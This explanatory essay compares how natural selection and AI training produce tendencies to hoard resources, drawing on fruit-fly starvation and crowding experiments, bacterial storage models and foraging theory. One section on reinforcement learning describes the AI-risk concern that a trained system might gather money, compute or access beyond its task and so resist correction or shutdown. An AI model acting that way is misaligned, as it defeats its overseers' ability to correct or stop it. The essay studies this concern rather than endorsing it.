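# When selection produces resource-accumulating dispositions, in organisms and in trained AI systems

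## What does it mean for selection to favour accumulation?

Some organisms take food as fast as they can reach it, others build up fat or bury seeds, and a few leave available food uneaten. Biologists trace much of this variety to natural selection, in which heritable traits that improve survival and reproduction become more common. AI developers use a loosely similar procedure when they score a system's behaviour and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. For both processes, we can ask which conditions produce a tendency to gather or keep more than present needs require.

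Selection can favour storing resources or work against it. In a long-running experiment in Las Vegas, researchers starve each generation of fruit flies until about a fifth of the adults remain alive, then breed the next generation from the survivors. *Starvation selection reduces and delays larval ecdysone production and signaling* (Clark and Gibbs, 2023) reports that after 130 generations the flies carry much more fat and survive about ten days without food, compared with three for their ancestors. *Advantages of storage in a fluctuating environment* (Kooi and Troost, 2006) presents a mathematical model of a chemostat, a vessel that feeds a population from a controlled flow of nutrients. With a constant flow, a species that stored nothing always displaced one that kept an energy reserve. Storage may be less of a burden to real cells than to those in the model. In *Bacterial glycogen provides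 short-term benefits in changing environments*, Sekar, Linker and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary *Escherichia coli* with mutants that could not draw on their glycogen, a starch-like store of sugar, and found that the two grew at comparable rates in steady conditions.

### Selection, fitness and disposition

The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives two of his wordings, which differ over whether parents must pass on fitness itself (1970) or physical and behavioural traits (1978). When all three conditions hold over repeated generations, the variant that reproduces better usually spreads. Darwin compared this process to animal breeding, but it doesn't require anyone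 to choose which individuals reproduce. Limited food and nesting sites, predators and disease ensure that only some do. The starving flies fall somewhere between breeding and selection without a chooser, because people imposed the famine but the flies' own bodies determined which survived it.

Philosophers have found two kinds of exception to Lewontin's conditions. Peter Godfrey-Smith describes two variants that leave the same number of offspring, but one does so in half the time. The quicker one spreads, so a population can change without meeting the conditions if fitness is measured as offspring per parent. Samir Okasha points out that a population can also meet the conditions and not change, if the parents with the most offspring are not the ones whose offspring resemble them.

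Godfrey-Smith's example is a reason to define fitness as the rate at which a heritable variant increases relative to others. Travis, Bassar and colleagues (2023), in *Density-Dependent Selection*, define fitness as "genetic representation within a population at some arbitrary point in the future". Which variant is fitter can depend on the point chosen, because a variant that leads after one season may have vanished after ten.

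A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, whatever inner state produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* gives "magnetic" and "fragile" as examples. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks. Similarly, an animal can be disposed to store food but never do so, because it never meets the circumstances that trigger the behaviour. Many philosophers of biology treat fitness itself as a probabilistic disposition. An organism well equipped to leave many offspring may leave none through bad luck.

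Resource accumulation means acquiring or keeping more than present use requires. A reserve is a store inside the body, and a hoard is a store outside it, where others can steal it. A store can exist without selection having favoured saving. Chapin, Schulze and Mooney (1990), in *The Ecology and Economics of Storage in Plants*, distinguish between stores that take material from growth or defence and stores that build up only because supply exceeds what the plant can use. (They use the word "accumulation" only for the second kind; here it covers both.) A 2023 paper on soil microbes, *Community composition and physiological plasticity control microbial carbon storage*, makes the same distinction between "reserve" and "surplus" modes. Surplus storage takes little from the organism at the time, so it needs little explaining. A store that slows growth does need explaining, because until the store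 becomes useful, the organism falls behind rivals that save less.

None of these definitions mentions wanting. *E. coli* stores sugar as glycogen using a few enzymes: one activates a sugar molecule, another adds it to a growing strand, and a third makes branches. Other enzymes break the strand down and release the sugar. Jakowec, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic interactions between glycogen and trehalose mediate adaptation to the stationary phase*, knocked out the gene for the strand-building enzyme. The mutants reached the same density as ordinary cells on the first day, but as food ran out, they lost about 90% of their living cells a day earlier than ordinary cells did. Once the ordinary cells had declined too, the two groups had similar numbers of survivors until the tenth day. Still, selection can act on a one-day delay in dying, and the cell does not have to foresee or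 fear the shortage.

### Four dispositions

People often use words like "greed" or "prudence" without distinguishing four tendencies. Fast acquisition is taking in resources at a high rate. Storage is keeping resources for later use. Risk aversion is accepting a lower average return to make the return less variable. Restraint is using a shared resource more slowly than a competitor could. An organism may have any of these without the others.

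Bacteria can take up sugar faster yet turn less of it into growth. *Escherichia coli metabolism under short-term repetitive substrate dynamics* reports that cells given sugar in pulses consumed it faster than cells given the same amount steadily, but their yield of new cell material was 30% lower. The paper raises the possibility that the cells simply wasted energy. It also suggests that faster uptake may have been worth the waste, because it leaves less sugar for slower competitors.

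Famine-selected flies show nearly the reverse. They are fat, but according to *Starvation Resistance is Associated with Developmentally Specified Changes in Sleep*, the adults eat less than ordinary flies and sleep more. Their larvae develop slowly and have a lower metabolic rate, which may be how they build up fat.

Storage and risk aversion can also occur separately. The leaves of most plants store starch by day and break it down at night. Night is entirely predictable, so the plant is covering a gap between supply and demand, not avoiding a risk. A plant that faces a real danger of fire or grazing may store against it, but Chapin and colleagues note that it can instead shorten its life cycle and reproduce before the catastrophe is likely to arrive. Such a short-lived plant avoids risk while storing little.

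Restraint, which means leaving food that one could take, is easy to confuse with efficiency. Travis and colleagues imagine a stable population in which a mutant appears that turns each unit of food into more offspring. It displaces the original type, and the population grows. They then imagine a mutant that is better at finding food. It also wins, by making food so scarce that the original type can no longer replace itself, and the population may end up smaller than before. Neither mutant is restrained. Whether a restrained mutant would gain depends on who eats the food it leaves. Restraint is also compatible with storage. A fishing crew that keeps within its quota and freezes the whole catch is restrained towards the fishery and accumulates fish.

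### Five questions to put to a selection regime

A selection regime is the set of conditions that decide which variants spread. Five of these conditions bear on resources: what is scored, over what period, whether resources carry over, whether shocks are shared, and who else draws on the resource.

Small differences in what organisms are selected for can change what they store. Slocumb, Regalado and colleagues (2015), in *Enhanced Sleep Is an Evolutionarily Adaptive Response to Starvation Stress in Drosophila*, compared flies from two breeding programmes. One programme removed food but left water, and the other removed both and added a drying agent. In each, about 15% of the flies lived to breed. The lines bred under hunger carried extra fat, while those bred under dryness carried extra glycogen, which yields water when broken down. One of the three hunger lines also gained glycogen. Neither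 programme made flies better at surviving heat, so the breeding had not produced all-round toughness or a general habit of stocking up.

The period over which fitness is measured matters because the drawbacks and benefits of storage may come at different times. Jakowec and colleagues also made a double mutant that could produce neither glycogen nor trehalose, a sugar that protects cells against stress. In mixed cultures this strain at first outcompeted ordinary cells, apparently because it took up resources more aggressively, but later its survival suffered. An experiment stopped early would have shown only the mutant's advantage. Chapin and colleagues argue more generally that the drawbacks of storage in plants depend on the time scale of the calculation, and that a short one will tend to leave out the catastrophes in which stores are useful.

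A store can increase fitness only if some of it lasts until its owner, or its owner's descendants, can use it. In some bacteria, the store itself passes from one generation to the next. Huang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Single-cell carbon storage dynamics drive conditional fitness in microbes*, followed tens of thousands of cells of *Cupriavidus necator*, a species that packs spare carbon into granules. When a cell divides, its daughters inherit the granules on an all-or-nothing basis, so some lineages get enough for another division and others get none. The granules brought no advantage when carbon was abundant, but when it ran out, they allowed about 30% more progeny before growth stopped. If an experimenter emptied every cell at each division, later generations would lose that benefit.

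Whether shocks are shared is a less obvious matter, and arithmetic shows it best. The philosopher Robert Brandon compares two types of organism that average two offspring a year. One leaves two every year; the other leaves one in odd years and three in even years. Suppose that each parent dies after breeding. After ten years a single founder of the steady type has

2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants,

and a single founder of the variable type has

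1⁵ × 3⁵ = 243.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the example but gives 512 for the steady type, which is one doubling too few. The variable type falls behind because all its members have their bad year together. If instead half of them left one offspring and the other half three every year, the type would average two a year and, in a large population, keep pace with the steady type. Selection can therefore favour caution when shocks are shared but not when they are independent, even if each individual faces the same odds in both cases.

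Finally, the value of leaving a resource unused depends on who else can reach it. Chapin and colleagues describe a plant that responds to mild drought by storing carbohydrate until the rain returns, instead of growing more roots and risking using up the water in the soil. A plant growing alone can use the remaining water later, but a neighbour rooted in the same soil may take it first. Hoards carry a similar risk, since other animals can steal them.

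### The vocabulary of training

Reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and score, has its own terms for some of these things. A policy is what a trained system does in each situation. An episode is one training attempt, and the reward is the score that training uses to strengthen or weaken the behaviour in that attempt. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a system learning to write computer programs, where each episode is a coding task. The reward is the number of automatic tests the program passes plus a grade from a second AI model. The training algorithm then adjusts the system's internal numbers to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The horizon is how far ahead consequences still count towards the reward. If it ends with the task, anything the system sets aside for the next task adds nothing to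 its score.

The essay also uses the word "motivations" for AI systems, but in a deliberately thin sense. Describing a system as seeking something is a way of modelling its inputs and outputs that helps to predict its decisions. The description does not imply that the system contains anything resembling a motive. A bacterium has a disposition to store sugar in a similar sense.

Resource accumulation matters for AI risk because a system that gathered money, computing power or access beyond what its task required could become hard for people to correct or shut down. Some people expect this of almost any capable optimizer (a system good at finding actions that serve a goal) with long-term goals, however its developers trained it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a short version of the argument, which is that long-term power is useful for almost any long-term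 goal. Others hold that only natural selection produces acquisitive creatures, and that a machine whose ancestors never competed for food has no reason to be acquisitive. The disagreement is largely about how much the selection regime matters. AI systems may also come under natural selection of their own once copies of them compete.

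## Does crowding select for taking more or for needing less?

As a population grows, less food is left for each member. Selection could then favour individuals that take a larger share, or individuals that can live and breed on a smaller one. Many ecologists of the 1960s and 1970s expected the second, based on the theory of r- and K-selection, named after two quantities in an equation for population growth. Researchers tested the theory by crowding fruit flies for many generations. In the first experiments, the flies evolved to eat faster and to need more food, though later experiments complicated that result.

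### From an equation to a list of traits

The logistic equation describes the growth of a population of N individuals as

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

Here r is the growth rate per individual when nothing limits growth, and K, the carrying capacity, is the population size at which growth stops. Dividing both sides by N gives the actual growth rate per individual, r(1 − N/K), which falls from nearly r when the population is small to zero when it reaches K.

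Suppose two types crowd each other equally, one with r = 1 and K = 100 and the other with r = 0.5 and K = 150. With 10 individuals in total, the first type grows at 0.9 per head and the second at about 0.47. With 100, the first type has stopped growing while the second still grows at about 0.17. The total therefore rises past 100, and the first type declines until it dies out. Robert MacArthur made the general argument in 1962. As Travis and colleagues summarize it, r reflects relative fitness in an unregulated population, and K reflects it in a regulated one.

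Reznick, Bryant and Bashey (2002), in *r- and K-Selection Revisited*, trace the popular version of the theory to a 1967 book on islands by MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson. The first colonists of an island find plenty of food, and selection favours those that multiply fastest (r-selection). Once the island fills up, selection favours those that can persist among many competitors (K-selection). A mainland population would stay under r-selection if storms or winters kept cutting it back. MacArthur and Wilson wrote only one paragraph about which traits would evolve. They expected r-selection to favour acquiring resources quickly and turning them quickly into offspring, and K-selection to favour using resources efficiently.

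Crowding doesn't necessarily select for efficiency, because there are other ways to outlast a competitor when food is scarce. MacArthur and Wilson, quoted in Mueller's *Density-dependent natural selection does not increase efficiency* (1990), reasoned that the winners in a crowded place are the genotypes that can still replace themselves at the lowest food level. That premise holds up well, but it doesn't support their conclusion that evolution there "favours efficiency of conversion of food into offspring".

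In 1970 Eric Pianka expanded the contrast into a table, which he had drawn up for an elementary biology class. The r column listed rapid development, early reproduction, small bodies, a single bout of breeding and a short life. The K column listed slow development, late reproduction, large bodies, repeated breeding, a long life, greater competitive ability and lower resource thresholds. The table's last row gave the overall result as "productivity" for r-selection and "efficiency" for K-selection.

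The table was easy to apply, and ecologists often applied it without checking what regulated the population they were studying. Reznick and colleagues describe a 1976 comparison of two lizard species. The investigator labelled one r-selected because it matured earlier and laid more clutches, then predicted from the label that it would have more food available, carry more fat and extract energy from food less efficiently. Most of the predictions were correct. But the study checked only superficially whether food was more abundant, and nobody knew whether crowding limited either species or whether predators could have produced the same differences.

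Pianka's list of r-selected and K-selected traits was also flawed. Travis and colleagues conclude that it describes fast-living and slow-living species better than it describes the effects of density. They consider a population in which crowding lowers births but does not affect survival. A trait that lengthens life is then r-selected under the formal definition, because it improves a rate that density does not affect, although Pianka listed long life as K-selected.

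By the early 1980s most researchers had moved to models based on which ages suffer the extra deaths. In these models, heavy mortality among adults favours early maturity. The models gave no general answer about scarce food, since one predicted that it would delay maturity and another predicted the reverse. They also had to account for population density, as guppies in Trinidad show. Guppies that live with large predators mature earlier than those living above waterfalls, where those predators are absent. When Reznick and colleagues simulated both kinds without crowding effects, the early-maturing fish multiplied faster in both places. Yet guppies that the researchers had moved above the waterfalls evolved to mature later. A later analysis that included crowding found the two types equally fit, each in its own habitat.

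### Two routes to the same victory

Both of the mutants that Travis and colleagues imagined, the efficient one and the better finder of food, displaced the original type. A model that includes the food explicitly makes it possible to put numbers on the two cases. Theirs has a resource R that regrows and a population C of consumers that eat it:

dR/dt = gR(1 − R/M) − fRC

dC/dt = cfRC − mC.

The resource regrows at rate g when scarce and levels off at M when nothing eats it. Consumers feed at rate f, turn food into offspring with efficiency c, and die at rate m. If the resource adjusts much faster than the consumers do, the equations for the resource and the consumers reduce to a logistic equation for the consumers, with intrinsic growth rate r = cfM − m.

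With c = 0.1, M = 100, m = 1, g = 1 and a feeding rate of f = 0.2, the first few consumers find the resource near 100, and their population grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 − 1 = 1 per head. The population stops growing when the resource has fallen to m/(cf) = 50, because births then equal deaths. At that point there are 2.5 consumers, in arbitrary units such as thousands.

A mutant that feeds twice as fast can invade this population. At a resource level of 50, it grows at 1 per head while the original type only holds steady, so it spreads and eats the resource down to 25. At that level, the original type shrinks at 0.5 per head and disappears. The mutant's population settles at only 1.875 because the resource regrows fastest at 50, half its maximum level. The resource supplies 25 units of food per unit of time at 50, but only 18.75 at 25.

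A mutant that instead doubles its conversion efficiency also eats the resource down to 25. It gets the same 18.75 units of food but makes twice as many offspring from each unit, so its population rises to 3.75. If the two mutants competed, neither would have an advantage. In this model, the winner is the type that can maintain its population at the lowest resource level, a rule ecologists call R* theory. A type can lower the level it needs by taking more or by needing less.

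Two more variants, with numbers chosen for illustration, show that the success of faster feeding can depend on the drawbacks that come with it. The first feeds four times as fast as the original but converts food only 60% as well. It can persist at a resource level as low as 20.8, so it displaces even the efficient mutant, although its population ends up at about 1. The second feeds twice as fast as the original, but its speed raises its death rate to 2.2. It outgrows the original on an empty island and then loses to it as the resource runs down.

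| Consumer | Feeding rate | Conversion | Death rate | Growth when rare (r) | Resource left | Population (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Fast feeder | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 25 | 1.875 |
| Efficient converter | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 25 | 3.75 |
| Fast and wasteful | 0.8 | 0.06 | 1 | 3.8 | 20.8 | 0.99 |
| Fast and short-lived | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 55 | 1.125 |

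Only the last variant matches the classic theory's prediction that a fast type wins when food is abundant and a slower type wins when it is scarce. For this to happen, fast feeding must have a drawback large enough to raise the food level at which the animal breaks even. The wasteful feeder has a drawback too, but it is too small to raise that level.

The fast feeder wins despite having the lower K, which seems to break MacArthur's rule. Travis and colleagues answer that the fast feeder would still have the larger population at any given resource level. Comparing K values also assumes that all individuals crowd each other equally, but a fast feeder removes more food than a slow one. A gain in r also doesn't have to come with a loss in K. In this model, changing the conversion or death rate can move both in the same direction. With these numbers, changing the feeding rate moves them in opposite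 directions only above a rate of 0.2. Raising the feeding rate from 0.15 to 0.2 increases r from 0.5 to 1 and K from about 2.2 to 2.5.

Consumers in the model turn food into offspring immediately, so the model cannot represent storage. They also share one resource, so any food that one type left uneaten would go to its rivals.

### What crowded fruit flies evolved

Laurence Mueller and Francisco Ayala published the first rigorous test in 1981. They set up six populations from a single stock of *Drosophila melanogaster*, keeping three at about 50 adults and letting the other three fill their containers, at about 1,000 adults. After eight generations, the crowded populations grew faster per head than the uncrowded ones when tested at high density, and more slowly when tested at low density.

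A decade later, Mueller, Guo and Ayala (1991) repeated the test in *Density-Dependent Natural Selection and Trade-Offs in Life History Traits*. For a better starting point, they took samples from six populations that had lived uncrowded for nearly 200 generations, then crowded them for 25. Compared with the uncrowded controls, the newly crowded populations grew faster at high density and more slowly at low density. The theory predicted this trade-off, which appeared after the experimenters imposed the change from low to high density.

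The theory did not predict how the flies would achieve it. Guo, Mueller and Ayala found in *Evolution of behavior by density-dependent natural selection* (1991) that larvae in the same populations had evolved to feed faster and to pupate away from the surface of the food. Researchers measure feeding rate by counting how often a larva retracts its mouthparts in a minute. Crowding also favoured "rovers", larvae that travel further while they feed, according to *How Social Experience and Environment Impacts Behavioural Plasticity in Drosophila*.

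These larvae fed faster, and Mueller wanted to know whether they also needed less food. He returned to the original six populations after about 125 generations and measured efficiency as the smallest amount of food a larva needed to complete development. He put 100 newly hatched larvae in a vial with a measured amount of yeast, counted the adults that emerged, and repeated this at ten food levels. Because the uncrowded populations were small, harmful genes might have become fixed in them by chance, so he also tested crosses between populations of the same kind, in which such effects should largely disappear. Among the crosses, crowd-adapted larvae needed 0.43 milligrams of yeast if male and 0.45 if female, while larvae from the uncrowded populations needed 0.19 if male and 0.24 if female.

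The results from the uncrossed populations were less consistent, and in one of the three matched pairs the uncrowded larvae needed more food. A second experiment gave clearer results. Mueller put each larva in its own vial with between 3.5 and 5.5 milligrams of yeast, much more than in the first experiment because a lone larva spoils much of its food by moving through it. Of 150 larvae from the uncrowded populations, 84 survived, compared with 28 of 150 from the crowded populations. At the lowest food level, no larvae from the crowded populations survived. Any genetic damage in the small populations would have harmed the uncrowded larvae, so it can't explain why they did better.

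Unlike in the model, the food in a crowded vial also doesn't regrow. Larvae scramble for a fixed supply, and each must reach a minimum size before the food runs out. A larva that needs more food can therefore starve one that needs less, if it eats faster. Suppose 50 larvae that need 0.45 milligrams each share 35 milligrams of yeast with 50 larvae that need 0.24, and the first group eats twice as fast. (The requirements are close to Mueller's, but the difference in speed is invented.) The fast larvae get about 0.47 milligrams each and survive. The slow ones get about 0.23 and die, although 35 milligrams would have been more than enough for 100 larvae of their kind.

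Mueller suggested that the two traits are physiologically linked, since larvae that feed faster are also more active and have higher metabolic rates. If so, the extra food requirement is a correlated response, meaning that it evolved because it is linked to faster feeding, not because selection favoured it. He also warned that nobody yet knew how far the result would extend to other organisms, or even to other *Drosophila* species.

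Some of the flies' success had little to do with eating. When food is plentiful and wet, pupae on its surface tend to die. In one of Mueller's tests, 24 of 26 pupae on the surface died, compared with 12 of 68 on the side of the vial. Crowd-adapted larvae more often climb off the surface, which helps explain their better survival but not why they also grew into larger adults under crowding. Mueller found that they did not dig deeper into unused food.

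### When crowding does not favour faster feeding

A second set of populations, crowded only as larvae, evolved much the same combination of fast feeding and low efficiency, but the flies within them differed. In *A Genetic Polymorphism Maintained by Natural Selection in a Temporally Varying Environment*, Borash, Gibbs and colleagues (1998) separated the adults that emerged first from a crowded vial from those that emerged last, and bred each group for two generations in uncrowded conditions to remove effects of upbringing. Descendants of the early flies fed faster as larvae, while descendants of the late flies survived better, especially in crowded vials or in food containing ammonia. In uncrowded populations, early and late flies showed no such differences.

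Ammonia builds up in a crowded vial as larvae excrete it. Selection first favours larvae that eat fast and finish before the food becomes foul, then slower ones that can tolerate the ammonia. Borash and colleagues showed with a simple genetic model that selection can maintain both types indefinitely.

A later experiment produced good competitors that fed no faster than their ancestors. In *Evolution of increased larval competitive ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2016), Sarangi, Nagarajan and colleagues used descendants of the uncrowded controls from the second set. They reared about 600 eggs in 1.5 millilitres of food, compared with roughly 1,200 to 1,500 eggs in 5 millilitres in the earlier regime. After 112 generations, the crowded flies survived better than controls in competition with a marked strain. The researchers had measured feeding at generation 37 and found no real difference,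 with the crowded larvae retracting their mouthparts 108.8 times a minute and the controls 108.2 times. The crowded larvae also showed no loss of efficiency.

Instead, these flies had shortened their development, by about 10 hours in males and 15 in females. Their larvae needed less time on the food before they could complete development without it, and the adults were slightly lighter. Sarangi and colleagues think the depth of the food explains the difference between the experiments. Larvae feed in roughly the top centimetre. In a deep vial, many larvae crowd into that layer while their waste spreads into the food below, so the food stays usable long enough for larvae to benefit from eating quickly. In a shallow vial, the food runs out and turns toxic so soon that finishing early matters more. They have not tested this explanation directly, though they had ruled out the main alternative,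 a difference between species or stocks. By their figures, the shallow vials held more eggs per millilitre than the deep ones, so faster feeding did not evolve in the regime that was denser by that measure.

Trade-offs between r and K can also arise without faster feeding. In another species, *Drosophila ananassae*, crowding produced better competitors that fed no faster than controls. Dey, Bose and Joshi (2012) found in *Adaptation to larval crowding in Drosophila ananassae* that those populations had a higher K and a lower r.

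Results in bacteria were different again. In 1978 Leo Luckinbill reported that *E. coli* populations with higher growth rates also reached higher final densities. For *An Experimental Analysis of a Life History Theory* (1984), he kept bacteria under r-selection or K-selection for up to 400 generations and then competed the resulting strains against each other. He found no trade-off, because both regimes had selected for growth. The changes the theory predicted in efficiency, cell size and final density did not occur.

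In the consumer-resource model, r and K can rise together if selection improves conversion or survival, or if it raises a feeding rate that starts low enough. Any of these changes could account for the 1978 result, but Luckinbill did not measure the quantities needed to choose between them. The 1984 strains suggest another explanation, that an organism able to switch between two ways of living need not give up one to evolve the other. These bacteria could grow rapidly when fed and survive up to seven weeks of starvation at high density.

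A trade-off seems to exist in at least one natural population. *Differential genotype response to increased resource abundance helps explain parallel evolution* gives evidence that the two dominant water flea genotypes in a pond differ in this way, with one better at exploiting abundant food.

### What density alone can predict

The classic theory's predictions were most accurate for whole populations. Flies that had evolved in crowded conditions multiplied faster in those conditions than other flies did, and in the first experiments they multiplied more slowly in uncrowded ones. The theory's predictions about how individuals acquire and use food were nearly backwards. MacArthur and Wilson expected rapid acquisition to evolve where food is abundant and efficiency where it is scarce, but the flies in the first crowding experiments evolved rapid acquisition and became less efficient. When researchers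 later reared some of the fast-feeding populations at moderate densities, their feeding rates quickly fell to the level of the controls, which suggests that fast feeding is a disadvantage for larvae with few competitors.

The prediction that crowding produces individuals that compete better has held up fairly well. Travis and colleagues find this in nearly all the *Drosophila* experiments, in Luckinbill's 1978 work on *E. coli*, and in wild guppies and pitcher-plant mosquitoes from dense populations, though not in Luckinbill's work on the single-celled *Paramecium*. But an organism can compete better by eating faster, finishing sooner or tolerating waste, and it need not be generally bolder in seeking food. Crowding favoured far-ranging fly larvae, but high density favoured great tits that explored less.

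Travis and colleagues argue that predicting which trait will evolve requires knowing what causes harm in a dense population, at which stage of life it acts, and which traits affect survival or breeding at that stage. The harm may come from something other than a food shortage. Where predators regulate a population, the fittest type is the one that can persist alongside the most predators, and a larger appetite may not help.

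Crowding can also produce contests over things whose supply competition doesn't change, such as nest sites and refuges. If a cliff has room for 100 nests, a better fighter can take a site from a weaker one, and its descendants may eventually hold all 100. The number of breeding pairs stays the same, so a strong disposition to seize and hold resources can evolve without changing the carrying capacity.

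## When does a costly store pay for itself?

A larva that eats faster than its neighbours benefits at once, but an animal that stores food grows more slowly or breeds later, and benefits only if it runs short of food while it still has the store. Whether storing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often shortages come and how much of the store lasts until then.

### The cost of carrying a reserve

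Bacterial reserves tend to fill when nutrients are plentiful and empty when they are scarce, as Nev and van den Berg (2017) note in *Optimal management of nutrient reserves in microorganisms under time-varying environmental conditions*. Keeping them full takes a lot of a growing cell's resources. Terradot, Beica and colleagues (2018), in *Survival of the Fattest*, modelled a cell that imports sugar, converts it into the raw material for proteins, and holds a stock of that material. Growth dilutes the stock, so each time the cell doubles in size, it has to make a second stock as well as a second set of working parts.

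Suppose the stock equals 1% of the cell's working mass. The cell then needs 1.01 units of material for every unit of working mass it adds, so it grows about 1% more slowly than a cell with no stock. In the time a lineage with no stock doubles 100 times, the storing lineage doubles about 99 times. If the two began in equal numbers, the lineage with no stock then outnumbers the other by about two to one.

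Terradot and colleagues could vary a cell's storage capacity over several orders of magnitude without affecting its growth rate, as long as the stock stayed small. Larger stocks slowed growth, especially in rich media, but they helped when conditions improved. A cell that moves to a richer medium has to make more ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. A larger stock smoothed this change and increased the cell's production of new material during it. The benefit of storage grew with the frequency and size of the fluctuations.

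In experiments by Sekar, Jakowec and their colleagues, *E. coli* benefited from storing glycogen only when the food supply changed or ran out.

Kooi and Troost asked whether storage would evolve in a fluctuating environment. They varied the nutrient supply to their model chemostat in a regular cycle, then introduced mutants that stored slightly more or less than the resident population. To see whether a mutant would spread, they calculated the factor by which its numbers change over one complete cycle while it is still rare. The mutant spreads if this factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. For example, a mutant that shrinks to 0.6 of its numbers in the lean half of the cycle and multiplies by 1.8 in the rich half has a factor of 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08, so it spreads.

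Under a constant supply, the species without storage always won. When the supply fluctuated, there were two stable outcomes, one with storage and one without, and which one the population reached depended on where it started. A population that stores nothing can therefore stay that way even where a large store would be stable, because mutations change storage in small steps and the first steps bring no net benefit. A storing and a non-storing species could also coexist for a time, but one of them always disappeared as they continued to evolve.

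### What starved flies gained and lost

The famine-selected flies of Las Vegas show the disadvantages a large reserve can have for an animal. They last about ten days without food, while their ancestors lasted three. Clark and Gibbs report that the experiment has three starved populations of about 10,000 flies each and three control populations, which normally have constant access to food and survive only three days when it is withheld. Females in one starved population averaged 10.5 days without food, and those in the other two averaged 8.2 and 8.5.

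Clark and Gibbs found that adults of the most starvation-resistant population emerged about 34 hours later than the controls. The larvae entered their third and last stage only about two hours late but formed pupae almost 16 hours late, and the pupal stage also lasted longer. These larvae produced less ecdysone, the hormone that times the stages of an insect's development, and produced it later. When the researchers added ecdysone to their food, the larvae made up part of the delay but starved sooner as adults. Slow development is therefore part of how these flies build up fat, and a mutation that sped it up would probably reduce their reserve.

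A delay of a day and a half matters little when the experimenter starves the adults and breeds the survivors. It would matter more in crowded vials like those in the previous experiments, where late larvae ate food already contaminated with ammonia.

A shorter experiment produced larger reserves without this delay. In *Adaptation to fluctuating environments in a selection experiment with Drosophila melanogaster* (2017), Kubrak, Nylin and colleagues starved flies only in every other generation, for three to four days, which at first killed about half of them. In six populations, a two-hour cold shock always came before the famine, so the flies could have used it as a warning. In six others, the cold shock came as often before good conditions as before a famine. Six more populations experienced neither cold shocks nor famines.

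After 12 generations, females survived without food for about 105 hours in the populations with the reliable warning, about 101 hours in those with the unreliable warning, and about 87 hours in the controls. The selected flies laid as many eggs as controls early in life and roughly 35 to 45% more at 14 days old, and they developed no more slowly. Earlier experiments had led the researchers to expect that flies better able to survive starvation would lay fewer eggs and develop more slowly. The selected flies also ate more when young, whereas the fat flies in Las Vegas eat less than ordinary ones.

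The flies did not evolve to use the cold shock as a warning. If they had, those that felt the cold should have switched into a hardier state and outlasted the others. Instead, the shock shortened their survival by about eight hours, compared with four in the controls. Kubrak and colleagues had considered this possible because the original population may have had little genetic variation in how flies respond to cold. The flies evolved a compromise that worked in both kinds of generation. Their extra reserves, especially in females, were mainly carbohydrate, which an animal can mobilize faster than fat. The researchers think this suits a fly that may need to survive a famine but should breed quickly if none arrives.

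The two experiments differ too much to show that storage has no drawbacks. The shorter one added about 18 hours of survival, and the longer one added a week. A small reserve may have drawbacks too slight to detect, as in the model cell. In the shorter experiment, the researchers measured stores and feeding in the control flies before selection began and in the selected flies after it ended, so some of the difference may come from changes in the laboratory over those months. They measured survival and egg-laying in all the populations at the same time, so those results are more reliable.

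### Why the best reserve is finite

An animal can do better by limiting its reserves than by storing as much as it can, even though reserves protect it against starvation. *Fatness and fitness* (Higginson, McNamara and Houston, 2016) models an animal that chooses at each step whether to forage or rest. Foraging finds food 40% of the time but exposes the animal to predators. Fat makes escape harder, and the model assumes that a predator is three times as likely to kill an animal with full reserves as one with none. The animal starves if its reserves reach zero. The best strategy is to forage when reserves are at 19 units or below and rest when they are higher.

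A simplified version of the trade-off shows why the threshold is where it is. An animal that finds food on 40% of its attempts fails n times in a row with probability 0.6ⁿ. Suppose that an animal with reserves for n steps starves with that probability, and that each further step's worth of fat adds 10 in 100,000 to its chance of being caught. (The second figure is invented.) Deaths per 100,000 animals are then:

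| Reserve, in steps | Starvation | Predation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,799 | 70 | 2,869 |
| 12 | 218 | 120 | 338 |
| 17 | 17 | 170 | 187 |
| 22 | 1 | 220 | 221 |
| 27 | 0 | 270 | 270 |

Total mortality is lowest at 17 steps of stored fat, where one more unit would add as many deaths from predators as it prevents from starvation. Storing five steps too little raises mortality by about 80%, compared with 18% for storing five steps too much. Higginson and colleagues found the same asymmetry in every version of their model, including versions with long famines, so selection against being somewhat too fat is weak.

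At the best reserve, starvation causes only 17 of the 187 deaths, even though hunger is the reason these animals carry fat. Counting deaths by cause could therefore lead someone to underestimate how much hunger matters to them. Higginson and colleagues similarly argue that the number of deaths in historical famines is a poor measure of how strongly the risk of starvation shaped human fat storage.

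The threshold at which the animal stops feeding resembles satiation, but danger determines its level. In the model, the best threshold was very high when foraging carried no risk of predation. When switching between foraging and resting was dangerous, there were two thresholds. The animal feeds until its reserves reach the upper one and rests until they fall to the lower one, so an animal with reserves between the two may be doing either.

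Upkeep also limits the benefit of a large reserve. *Evolutionary success of the thrifty genotype* (Batta and Stephens, 2023) simulates foraging agents that burn energy faster when they have more of it stored, as heavier bodies do. Suppose an agent uses 1% of its energy at each step until its energy falls to a basic level, and a fixed amount per step after that. If it starts at the basic level, it lasts 100 steps without food. It lasts 169 steps if it starts with twice that amount, and 238 if it starts with four times that amount. Each doubling adds 69 steps, but the second takes twice as much food as the first.

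### A storage rule under constant plenty

A rule that serves an animal well where food varies can harm it where food is always abundant. Many explanations of obesity start from famine. The "thrifty genotype" hypothesis, for example, holds that people inherited a tendency to fatten when food was plentiful because their ancestors needed the reserves during famines. McNamara, Houston and Higginson (2015), in *Costs of Foraging Predispose Animals to Obesity-Related Mortality*, propose instead that the main benefit of fat is that it lets an animal stay home rather than forage.

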